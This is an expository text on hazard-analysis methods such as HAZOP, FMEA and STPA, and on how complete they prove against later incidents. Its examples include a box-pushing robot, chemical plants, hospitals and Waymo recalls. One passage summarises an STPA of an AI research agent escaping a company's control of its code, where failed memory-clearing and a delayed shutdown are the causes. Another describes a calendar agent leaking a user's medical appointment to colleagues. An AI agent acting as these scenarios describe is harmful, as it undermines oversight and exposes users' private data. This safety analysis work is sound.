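In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks for ways a design could depart from what it is supposed to do. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe how to run one. The team divides the plant into sections, often single pipelines, and the designer explains the intention of each section, such as what should flow through the pipe and how fast. The leader then goes through a list of *guide words*, such as "more" and "reverse". Combining a guide word with a quantity gives a deviation, such as "more flow".

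For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, the team records a problem and names someone to deal with it. It doesn't stop to work out a difficult solution, because that would hold up the search.

The guidelines include an example from an invented refinery that cleans used kerosene. Under "high pressure", the team notes that a loss of cooling water could raise the pressure in the distillation column, and it recommends an alarm that also shuts off the gas supply to the furnace. The team also finds that after an ordinary shutdown, the cooling column may suck in air through a vent, and the air could form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start. The refinery keeps the air out with a steady trickle of nitrogen. Nothing has to break for this hazard to arise, so a search for broken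 parts could easily miss it. The Department of Planning also considers FMEA ineffective at finding accidents that need several failures at once.

Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies that run offshore installations for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. They note that the same hazard can come up under several guide words, which is tedious but gives the team another chance to notice it. They also warn that a team can discuss every listed deviation and still not recognise what would cause one or what it would lead to. Some guide words cover so much that the result depends on the skill of the leader and the team. Rushton and colleagues thought that some companies' procedures dealt poorly with start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are often more dangerous than normal operation.

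### Two analyses of the box-pushing robot

The robot's intention is easy to state: push the box from the start to the far wall as quickly as possible. A team might fill in its worksheets like this:

| Method | Prompt | What happens | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | "Find the box" fails | The robot mistakes a plant pot for the box | A broken pot |
| FMEA | "Stop at the wall" fails | The robot stops too late | Dented plaster |
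| HAZOP | No | The box is stuck and the wheels spin | Marks on the floor |
| HAZOP | More | The box moves too fast | A bruised ankle |
| HAZOP | Less | The box stops short | A blocked doorway |
| HAZOP | As well as | The box arrives, and something else happens too | Dirt on the rug |
| HAZOP | Part of | The box arrives without some of its contents | Someone trips over them |
| HAZOP | Reverse | The robot backs up | An injured cat |
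| HAZOP | Other than | The robot leaves the room | A fall down the stairs |

The dirty rug is missing from the FMEA rows because the robot carries out each step correctly. A team could still find it by asking whether a step has unintended effects. Rismani and colleagues included this question and also asked whether a function fails completely, works only in part or does too much.

The HAZOP guide word "as well as" covers unwanted side effects. The Department of Planning explains it as a case in which the design achieves all its intentions "together with some addition", such as an impurity in a chemical. The addition is a negative side effect if somebody minds it.

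However, the team still has to think of the rug. Suppose one team has walked through the room, and another has only the designer's map, which shows the start, the goal and the walls. When the leader asks what might happen "as well as" the box arriving, the first team can picture the pale rug and think of dirt. The second team might write "noise" or "scratches", and will consider the rug only if someone asks what is on the floor.

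*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes a general limit of hazard analysis methods. The methods can cover the logical types of hazard, but engineers have to supply the particular hazards from their own knowledge and intuition. Guide words therefore make it easier for a team to think of hazards, but they don't identify them for the team.

### When every part works

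*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, even when every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages.

The team first lists *losses*, which are outcomes the people affected would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the robot, one loss is damage to the owner's belongings, and one hazard is a dirty box touching something it can stain. Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. The owner gives the robot a task, the robot's planner sends commands to the wheels, and the sensors report where the robot is.

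In the third stage, the team looks for *unsafe control actions*. For each command, the team asks whether a hazard could arise if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or stops it too soon. For example, "push forward" is unsafe when the rug is just ahead, and "turn" is unsafe if it comes after the box has reached the rug.

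Finally, the team works out why each unsafe command might occur. One possible reason is a mistake in the *process model*, the controller's internal picture of what it controls. The robot's process model doesn't include surface types, so the robot pushes the box over the rug, as designed. Annotators who only approve or disapprove of pushes are never asked what the process model includes. The team asks this routinely, and so finds the missing feature that made correct labels useless in the box-pushing experiments.

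Someone still has to think of stains in the first stage. If the team had listed only injuries to people as losses, it would have considered ankles and stairs in the later stages, but might never have considered the rug.

### Searching the surroundings

All three methods begin with the system and its purpose. This suits a refinery, whose designers decide nearly everything in it, but a mobile robot goes into rooms that other people have furnished. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapted HAZOP for robots that work with people by combining it with UML, a standard notation for diagrams of systems. Robot manufacturers now use the method to look for hazards in a robot's tasks and its interactions with people.

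Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that much of what an autonomous robot encounters is unrelated to its task. They call these encounters *non-mission interactions*, and found that earlier analyses had often left them out. For example, one robot helps people stand and walk, and can drive itself across a room when called. Its published hazard analysis covered normal operation but listed no hazards from unrelated things in the room. A HAZOP of a therapeutic robot for disabled children had a similar gap. Dogramadzi and colleagues suggest that researchers may not have noticed the problem because they tested home robots in mock homes with most real-world hazards removed.

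*Environmental hazard analysis* starts with the robot's surroundings instead of its task. Analysts look for anything there that the robot might have to interact with, whether or not its designers planned for it. For each thing they find, they ask what interactions the robot needs to handle to do its job or just to keep operating. The method has its own sets of guide words to prompt ideas about interactions outside the robot's mission. Dogramadzi and colleagues developed it after early studies of robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, then tried it in several small trials. Harper and Caleb-Solly have since developed it further for autonomous systems that must behave predictably around hazards their specifications don't mention.

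In the box-pushing robot's house, analysts doing the survey would list the rug, the vase, the cat and both doors before anyone discussed pushing. They could then rely less on imagination, which helps a lot with harms like the dirty rug. The survey helps less with cables under the vinyl, unless the analysts lift the floor or ask whoever laid it. It also covers only one house on one day. A manufacturer can't visit every customer's home, and even the house it visited may have a new dog next month. Dogramadzi and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee a complete list, because a system's working life and surroundings have no fixed limits.

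Even a thorough team can miss a hazard at the edge of its scope. Suppose one team analyses the robot and another analyses the house. Each may assume that the other is covering damage to the floor. Turner recommends that both teams ask what the robot could do to the house and what the house could do to the robot. This duplicates some work and takes extra time, but it leaves fewer gaps.

### Hazard analyses of AI systems

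Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to AI systems that generate images from text. To find out how people build and use these systems, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate the technology. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining an image model with filters in a product, and a filmmaker using that product to plan a video. Across the three stages, they identified 22, 14 and 11 failure modes with FMEA and 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions with STPA, a total of 47 for each method.

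One finding was that a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the system might be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for.

Both methods found this problem, and STPA also found problems in how people work together. For example, the team responsible for ethical standards might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. In another case, the product team received no feedback from the filter that checks finished images, so it might set the image model's limits wrongly.

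As far as Rismani and colleagues knew, nobody had reported the problem with new words before. This suggests that the procedures can do more than repeat familiar harms. But the researchers compared their findings with published work and news reports, and didn't test whether a real filter removes such words. They acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that haven't occurred, and they didn't intend their lists to be complete. The 94 entries therefore show that the methods generate plausible ideas about AI, but can't be used to calculate completeness or discrimination. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) later turned STPA into a guideline covering the development and operation of AI systems.

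Mylius used STPA to examine how an AI company could lose control of its confidential code when an AI agent doing research there has access to it. Some of the causes he found were technical, such as a command to clear the agent's memory that fails without anyone noticing because nothing checks the result. Others were organisational, such as staff who detect a problem but put off shutting the agent down because the company is under competitive pressure to finish the work.

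This is a good example of an accident in which the shutdown command works perfectly and the danger comes from when people use it. But Mylius started from an existing list of 18 hazards and followed up only one, so his analysis shows that STPA can find new ways for a known hazard to arise. That is easier than finding a hazard nobody has listed. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

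*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much closer to the dirty rug example. An AI agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the people affected. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as it should, but mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

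Their version of STPA begins with everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it. The team asks what each of them values and turns each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The colleagues want to hear about changes promptly, so another is a late notice. To prevent these losses, the agent must leave private details out of its emails unless the user agrees, and it must email everyone in the meeting after each change. Starting with values helps the team find side effects that can occur when nothing fails. For example, a team that knows the robot's owner values a clean home has a reason to think about dirt even if the robot works perfectly.

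Doshi and colleagues then built a formal model of the agent and had a program check every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules, but none with them. This is a strong guarantee against the harms the team listed, at least in the model, but not against any others. The rules also depend on labels that mark which information is private. When a label is "unsure", the agent asks the user. An annotator who can only approve or disapprove of a push would also benefit from an "unsure" option.

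*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI, adding planning and action failures for agents and communication failures between agents that work together. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself writes hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include a report being emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered system description steering the whole analysis. The paper derives 21 principles from these hazards for the analyses the tool writes, and 8 for the system around it.

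### What a team gets and an annotator doesn't

A HAZOP team has much more information than an annotator who labels a robot's pushes in the box-pushing experiments. The team gets detailed diagrams, layout drawings and operating procedures, and the Department of Planning recommends visiting a similar plant if there is one. The annotator gets a state with four features. Either may overlook a rug that is missing from the description, but the team can ask the designer what is on the floor.

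The prompts also differ. The annotator answers a narrow question about one push on one surface, which is easy but gives them no reason to think about what else is in the room. A guide word is harder to answer because the team has to think of the harm themselves, but doing so can lead them to things that nobody put in the description.

The Department of Planning suggests a HAZOP team of five to eight people, including designers and someone who will run the plant. Browning's observation that somebody on a project often knows the crucial fact supports this. In the robot's case, that could be an electrician who knows about the cables. At least one team member must also have the authority to change the design. That member could order a sensor that detects surface types, which an annotator has no authority to do.

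These analyses take a lot of time. Rismani's lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each one, and Teikari expects a full HAZOP to take several weeks. The Department of Planning recommends keeping sessions to half a day where possible, because the work becomes tedious. A four-hour session with five to eight people takes 20 to 32 person-hours. By comparison, an annotator who spends ten seconds on each of 500 questions finishes in under an hour and a half.

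Repetition is a problem for both. Turner notes that a team may repeat some steps hundreds or thousands of times, so even a small chance of error matters. If each repetition has a 1% chance of a mistake, such as an overlooked deviation or a wrong label, 500 repetitions would produce about five mistakes.

Teams can also use records of past accidents. The Department of Planning suggests discussing incidents at similar plants during a HAZOP. For AI agents, a possible starting point is *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which collected 13,602 resolved problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 software projects and analysed 385 faults in detail. The resulting failures rarely stayed within one component, which is a reason not to rely on FMEA alone.

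A manufacturer could give annotators some of these advantages at little cost. It could provide photographs of the room, a list of past mishaps with household robots and a box for comments. It could also have a team survey some typical homes before anyone decides which features the robot will record.

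## What hazard analyses found and what they missed

Taylor and colleagues had an unusual chance to compare a hazard analysis with what happened next. The Danish company Grindsted Products was building a unit to distil methanol out of the chemical urethane in batches. Methanol is poisonous, but the greater danger was that hot methanol would leak and catch fire. The company's project engineer and safety officer worked with analysts from Risø National Laboratory to search the design for hazards. The group then listed the technical problems that arose when the plant started in November 1980.

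### Two hundred hazards on paper

The team began with a HAZOP of the drawings. It then did an *action error analysis*, going through the operating procedure step by step. For each action, the team asked what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all, and whether any equipment might be in an unusual state at that moment. As a cross-check, the team spent up to half an hour on a *hazard tree*, a structured checklist based on about 2,000 past accidents. Finally, two people checked the plant itself just before and during start-up.

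| Method, in order of use | Person-hours | Running total of hazards found, out of about 200 visible on the drawings |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 25 | 35% |
| Action error analysis | 45 | 99% |
| Hazard tree | 1.5 | 99.5% |
| Safety officer's checks | 24 | 100% |

HAZOP's figure was only 35%, but the team had no written operating procedures yet, and it needed them to know what counted as a deviation. A batch plant has no single normal state, because it fills, heats, distils under vacuum, drains and rinses, and a temperature that is right at one stage can be wrong at the next. The table also doesn't show how much action error analysis would have found alone, because a hazard that both methods could reveal counts only towards HAZOP, which came first.

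The team found new hazards at about the same rate with both methods, roughly 2.8 per person-hour. It was therefore still far from finding every hazard when the HAZOP ended, although a team that stopped there might well have thought it had finished. Reunanen and Suokas (1986) had a similar result with recovery boilers, which can explode. They identified 13 hazards with their first method and then 41 with a more detailed HAZOP.

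The HAZOP led to 12 changes in the distillation unit's design, and the action error analysis led to 23. Taylor and colleagues think later design work would have led to about half of the HAZOP's changes anyway, but at greater cost. One of the 12, swapping a sight glass and a splash trap on the drawing, took less than a minute with an eraser and pencil.

Listing common causes on the forms seems to have helped the team find more problems. The team had earlier analysed a design that included a reactor, using forms that listed only possible deviations. For the distillation unit, it used forms that also listed common causes. On the equipment that both designs shared, the team recorded 19 problems, up from 9. Some of the increase probably came from practice, since the team had already seen similar equipment. But the team noticed that the list of causes gave people ideas late in a long series of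 sessions, when imagination and patience were low.

Start-up revealed about 20 more hazards that nobody could have found from the drawings. Counting them lowers the completeness of the desk work to about 90%. Discrimination, the share of listed hazards that still looked significant once the plant was finished, was also about 90%.

These are very good results, but the completeness figure is probably too high. Taylor and colleagues wrote their report immediately after start-up and calculated completeness assuming they already knew every hazard. They call it a "Half Term Report" and say that only several years of operation can show how well the analysis worked. They left repair and maintenance out of the analysis, so hazards that arise only during that work are also missing from the total.

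### Five ways to miss a hazard

Taylor and colleagues divide the misses into mistakes in applying a method and problems the method does not cover. The start-up problems they report can be divided further, into five kinds that need different remedies.

Some hazards depended on *details absent from the description*. The drain cocks on the steam jacket were neatly installed, but a jet of hot water from them would have hit the insulation on another pipe and splashed the operator. Design drawings rarely show where a drain cock points. Once someone noticed the problem, a few short pieces of pipe fixed it. Similarly, the rug was missed because it was not on the box-pushing robot's map.

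Others were *outside the scope*, because the team had analysed the normal steps of production but not what an operator might want to do when a step went wrong. The control program let a drain valve change position at only one stage of the distillation, which prevented operators from sending leaking methanol to a drain, a sensible safety measure. Another fault in the program stopped operators from restarting a step they had interrupted. In a companion report, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they haven't investigated. That knowledge wouldn't have fixed the valve problem, but the team would have known where to look next.

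The team had raised the most alarming problem but not resolved it. A single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The team's notes showed that it had already noticed the general problem, and engineers had added safeguards to other valves. They hesitated to put a second valve under the kettle because thick residue might freeze in it, and an ambiguous note left the matter open until the last days of testing. Taylor and colleagues drew a general rule from this: "After finding a solution to a safety problem, reanalyse the solution."

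The team had also foreseen that the product could freeze and block the condenser, but judged the problem minor because the cooling water should have been warm enough to prevent freezing and a burst disc would have released any excess pressure. In practice, the water was sometimes colder, and blockages more frequent, than expected. Analysts can often tell from a drawing that a disturbance is possible, but its size and frequency may depend on numbers that nobody has until the plant runs.

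Finally, one problem was *not predictable from existing knowledge*. The residue slowly formed a scum, so operators couldn't fill a 100 kg drum in one go. Taylor and colleagues found this difficult to explain even after seeing it.

Of these examples, the scum was the only problem nobody could reasonably have known about. The kettle valve and the condenser were already in the team's own notes, anyone walking round the plant could have seen the drain cocks, and asking about interruptions would have exposed the faults in the control program. Labels can also contain information that nobody uses. If the robot's owner says there may be cables under the vinyl and nobody follows this up, the robot will still snag the cable even though the owner foresaw the harm.

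### Comparing the lists with incident reports

Grindsted's start-up took four days after a week of checks. Incident records cover much longer periods, and several researchers have compared them with hazard analyses.

In 2009, Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams apply FMEA to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then collected 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. The teams had listed the types of failure behind 13 of them, or 59%. Of the other nine incidents, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. If the teams had also listed "dose omitted", they would have covered 20 incidents, or 91%.

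All these incidents happened before the analysis, in the hospitals where the team members worked. The comparison therefore tests whether people list failures that have already occurred around them, which should be easier than foreseeing new ones. Omitted doses don't fit any of the five kinds of miss at Grindsted. The teams didn't list them, even though giving the drugs was within the scope and omitted doses were the most common failure in the incident database.

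A study of lung cancer treatment gives a possible reason. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an FMEA by seven staff at a British radiotherapy centre, who listed 36 failure modes in about 30 hours of combined staff time. The list did not cover 13 of the 38 incidents that staff had reported among the 750 patients treated between April 2017 and March 2019. Six of the 13 were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two, staff failed to take a weekly image, and in one, nobody told the patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

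Gilmore and Rowbottom noticed that the team had talked mainly about people doing the wrong thing, and much less about people acting late or not at all. Omitted doses are also failures to act. Action error analysis makes omissions harder to overlook because its list of questions for every step includes "action omitted". Robots can also cause harm by not acting, for example by leaving a door open behind them, and an annotator who judges only pushes is unlikely to think of such harm.

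The order of events is less clear in this study than in the hospital one, because Gilmore and Rowbottom date the incidents but not the FMEA. But the service was already running, and the facilitator drew up the first list of failures partly from old risk assessments, so the result is better evidence of how well staff can describe a service they know than of how well they can predict a new one. The missed incidents had low average severity scores. The paper also cites an earlier radiotherapy study, by Yang and colleagues, in which an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents.

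HAZOP has done slightly better in similar comparisons. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, measured it in two ways. *Coverage* is the share a method finds of the hazards it is meant to look for, with other methods used to fill in the list. *Validity* is the share it finds of the hazards that appear in accident reports. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives Suokas's results for HAZOP as 89% coverage and 71% validity. The two percentages are shares of different sets of hazards, but the gap suggests that HAZOP does not look for some of the things that contribute to accidents. Suokas also found that the search depended heavily on judgement, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

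In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) examined 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified. The share was 55% overall, 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of what the plant was doing were the hardest to identify.

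Nobody applied the methods to these plants for the study, so the figures depend on judgements by people who already knew what had gone wrong. Given the hindsight bias in Fischhoff's experiments, 55% may be too high. The differences between the three areas are more convincing, because hindsight probably affected all of them. They are also a reason for caution about labels, since a household robot shares its space with people who move furniture, misread warning lights and forget to shut doors.

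### An analysis that came first

*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes how a hospital department in Erlangen, Germany, compared incident reports with 23 failure modes from an earlier FMEA. In September 2022, the department launched a reporting system that showed staff these failures as buttons, with another button for anything new. In about 15 months, staff sent in 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis. Of these 133, 91 (68%) matched a failure already on the list.

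This percentage depends heavily on one common problem. In 68 reports, someone had not marked, or had wrongly marked or labelled, organs on a scan that doctors needed to protect from radiation. Without that failure mode, the list covers only 23 of 65 reports, or 35%. The list also covers a smaller share of failure modes than of reports. The 91 matching reports involved 11 listed failure modes, and the other 42 reports led to 16 new ones, so the original list contained 11 of 27, or 41%. An analysis can therefore cover most reports but miss most kinds of failure, if the kinds it lists are the common ones.

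The 16 added failures were no less serious than the original 23, according to the department's own risk scores. At the British centre, by contrast, the missed incidents were mild. But a comparison of 16 failures with 23 could easily miss a moderate difference, and the scores are products of ordinal ratings, so they have the problems described earlier.

One new entry describes a clerk who mistypes a patient's details, fails to find the existing record and creates a second one, so staff may not see that the patient has had radiotherapy before. Another describes an experimental deep-learning program that outlined a tumour doctors had already treated. A third describes a safety system that checks the patient's identity only about every 15 seconds, so staff might start treating the next patient before it blocks the beam. Someone who knew the equipment could have thought of these problems beforehand,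 but they depend on how particular programs and records work together, which is hard to see from a general map of the treatment process.

Kornek and colleagues also built a way to update the list. A safety officer works back from each new kind of report to the failures that could have contributed to it. A team from several professions reviews the proposed additions, and staff then see them as new buttons. The system also compares how often each failure is reported with how often the experts expected it. Over the study period, there was enough evidence to raise only one of the 23 frequency ratings. The researchers never lower a rating, because a lack of reports may only mean that staff aren't reporting.

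This is a good model for a robot whose owner can report mishaps, since each report could lead to a new feature or a new question for annotators. It can't prevent the first accident of a new kind. But 32 of the 304 reports were near misses and only six were adverse events, so a department that collects near misses can often learn about a failure before it harms anyone.

### What prevention does to the record

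Incident records understate how much hazard analyses foresee. Grindsted built all of the team's recommendations into the plant, so the hazards those changes removed couldn't appear at start-up. Someone who saw only the list of start-up problems might conclude that the team had foreseen very little.

Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, analysts find 90 of them, and engineers remove 81 of those 90. That leaves 9 hazards that the analysts foresaw and 10 that they missed. If each causes one incident, the analysis will seem to have covered 9 of 19, or 47%, although its completeness was 90%. In general, if C is the true completeness and r is the share of foreseen hazards that engineers remove,

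apparent completeness = C(1 − r) / (C(1 − r) + 1 − C)

When r is zero, this equals C. As r approaches one, it falls towards zero, even for an excellent analysis.

This can't explain the omitted doses in the study by Shebl and colleagues, because those incidents happened before the FMEA could change anything. It may have had some effect at the British radiotherapy centre, which already had safeguards against known errors at each step. If so, the figure of 25 of 38 understates how many of the original dangers the staff could have named. The bias should be strongest for severe hazards, because engineers try hardest to remove those.

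Prevention also distorts discrimination, since a hazard that someone has removed looks like a false alarm. In Erlangen, nobody reported 12 of the 23 original failure modes. Some of these may never have been real dangers. Others may be rare, or existing checks may have stopped them, or staff may have seen them and not reported them. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events found in a review of patients' records. *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* (2025) also warns that the number of incidents doesn't always reflect outcomes.

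Labels have the same problem. If an annotator marks the rug and the robot goes around it, the household's record of mishaps will include the broken vase that the annotator forgot, but not a dirty rug. The month-long test of labels suggested earlier would therefore be fair only if the robot worked without the labels. Doing so is reasonable in a simulator or with a washable rug, but much harder to justify where someone could get hurt.

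### Estimating the hazards on nobody's list

Another way to estimate completeness doesn't require anything to go wrong. *Capture-recapture* comes from biology, where researchers tag some animals, release them and later check what share of a second catch has tags. For hazards, two teams make separate lists. If the first list has n₁ hazards, the second has n₂, and m are on both, then the second team found m/n₁ of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all N hazards, then n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives

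N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With lists of 20 and 30 hazards and 15 in common, the estimated total is 40. The formula fails if the lists have nothing in common, and it tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small. The Chapman correction reduces both problems by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) used this correction in a study of London clinics for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, looked for risks in the same service on the same day. One group spent six hours on a version of FMEA for healthcare and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on the *structured what-if technique*, in which a facilitator asks what would happen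 if each step went wrong, and listed 61.

Some risks matched only in part, such as patients' special requirements on one list and their transport needs on the other. If each partial match counts as half, the lists shared about 23 risks, and the estimated total was 190. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, so about 80 may have been on neither list. On this estimate, the FMEA group found 38% of the risks and the what-if group 32%. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group considered most serious, none had a full match on the other list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all.

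The figure of 190 is uncertain because it depends on what counts as a match. The same formula gives about 258 if partial matches don't count and about 150 if they count in full.

Caseley and colleagues found far more agreement between the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. An independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the assessment phase, and a second auditor, who hadn't seen the first result, compared them again at the end.

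| Comparison | Lengths of the two lists | On both | Different hazards listed | Estimated total | Estimated completeness of each list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin service | 72 and 61 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 | 38% and 32% |
| Defence contractors, halfway | 45 and 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 | 67% and 49% |
| Defence contractors, end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 | 85% and 87.5% |

It makes sense that the contractors did better, since they employed experienced safety engineers and each spent about 350 hours on tasks related to finding hazards, while the clinic staff were new to the methods and had a few hours. Even so, one contractor overlooked excessive vibration and the other overlooked inadequate ventilation, both of which seem obvious once mentioned.

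The final estimate of 47 hazards was also lower than the 56 different hazards that the two lists contained halfway through. Some hazards may have disappeared as the designs developed, the contractors may have merged entries, or the second auditor may have accepted looser matches than the first. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' work had matured. That is plausible, but one long entry such as "human error" can replace three specific ones without anybody knowing more or less about the equipment. The improvement from 22 shared hazards to 35 is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the contractors had found almost everything.

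### When both teams have the same blind spots

Capture-recapture assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because some hazards are easier for everyone to find than others.

Suppose there are 100 hazards. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each team lists 45 easy hazards and 5 hard ones, 50 in all. The expected overlap is 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 hazards. By that estimate, each team has found about 82% of the hazards, although the true share is 50%.

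The overlap, m, depends on the average of p × q, where p and q are the two teams' chances of finding a particular hazard. If the same hazards are easy for both teams to find, this average is larger than the average p times the average q, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance. Since m is in the denominator, the estimated total is then too low. A hazard that neither team has any chance of finding has no effect on the estimate.

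Earlier investigations of the service in the warfarin study had shown that one of its main problems was communication with other healthcare providers, especially family doctors. Both groups' lists largely left this out because the groups worked from the same diagram, which covered only what the service itself controlled. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood samples. Neither list included patients' understanding of their treatment, another central issue in earlier work. One group raised it but "parked" it because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

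Potts and colleagues therefore recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. The estimated 80 unlisted risks may not include these problems, because the formula can't account for hazards that neither group could see from the diagram they shared.

The estimate can also be too high if two methods direct attention to different things, because their lists will then overlap less than chance would suggest. This may have happened to some extent in the warfarin study, where the groups used different methods. The contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard and used similar techniques, so their estimate is more likely to be too low. Asking two annotators to label the same four features has the same weakness, since they may agree almost perfectly about the rug and both miss the cables.

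### The practitioners' reply

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs), says that a well-run HAZOP finds most accident scenarios and nearly all the major ones. To do this, a HAZOP needs a competent leader, people who know the plant, accurate drawings and procedures, and separate analyses of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The consultancy estimates that 70–80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, yet more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited don't analyse those periods properly. When its own HAZOPs missed something, it was usually because the client hadn't agreed to include those periods.

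Grindsted's experience supports this. Analysing the procedure step by step raised the share of hazards found from 35% to 99%, and several of the remaining problems involved stopping or restarting the plant. The clinic staff who listed a third of the estimated risks were beginners with very little time, so their results are weak evidence of what an expert team can do.

The Process Improvement Institute also had pairs of equally expert teams analyse the same unit at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. Equally trained experts who look at the same drawings probably miss many of the same things, so the share of major scenarios that both teams missed could be much higher than the 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) expected if their misses were independent. The consultancy doesn't give the number of sites or describe how it matched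 the findings, and it sells the service it is assessing.

The consultancy's claim that later accidents appear in the reports of well-run HAZOPs has a similar weakness. After an accident, a vague line such as "high pressure, possible release" can look like a prediction. The claim may also be circular, because anyone who finds a missed scenario can decide that the HAZOP wasn't well run. The consultancy admits that teams sometimes miss dangerous chemical reactions, and attributes this to poor management of safety information at the site. That may be right, but a team still has to work with the information it gets.

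The practitioners are probably right that the largest gap comes from leaving out parts of the plant's operation, and that companies could close much of it. It is harder to establish whether the remainder is as small as they think. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, notes that HAZOP and FMEA can't themselves show that a team has thought of everything. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call identifying scenarios an "Achilles heel" of risk assessment and say that many accidents followed scenarios nobody had considered early on. They recommend continuing to learn from near misses and upsets after the analysis, and describe software that searches accident databases for cases that fit a particular plant.

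Software can also generate scenarios, but it may be much worse than a human team at leaving out wrong or useless ones. Pasman and Rogers report that only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one automated HAZOP program were correct and useful, though the developers of other programs claim much better results. At Grindsted, where people did the work, the figure was about 90%.

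## Side effects of AI systems in use and whether anyone foresaw them

A hazard analysis produces a dated list, which is fairly easy to compare with later events. For AI systems already in use, someone usually has to search for any earlier warning case by case.

### Closed lanes

The Washington Times (2026) reports that on April 11, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi near Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on April 19. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure.

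In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars that used its fifth-generation driving system, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo said the cars could enter construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zones, or because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and returned the cars to freeways on June 25, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

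It happened again in November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said three Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department barred the company from the state's freeways. A recall followed, which Chen (2026) covers in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy.

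There was a written warning of the November events, because Waymo had described nearly the same defect to the regulator five months earlier. Of the five kinds of miss at the Grindsted plant, this is closest to the kettle valve, a problem the team had raised but not resolved. Waymo says the second recall concerns "unusual circumstances", so the June update may have prevented the common ways of entering a closed lane but not some rarer ones.

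No written warning from before April has turned up, but one could easily be in a test log that outsiders never see, so this doesn't prove that nobody foresaw the problem. Roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, and it would be surprising if nobody at Waymo had thought about them. Better foresight from annotators might not have helped. Almost anyone would label "drive between the cones" as harmful, but a car can't apply that label if it doesn't recognise the construction zone.

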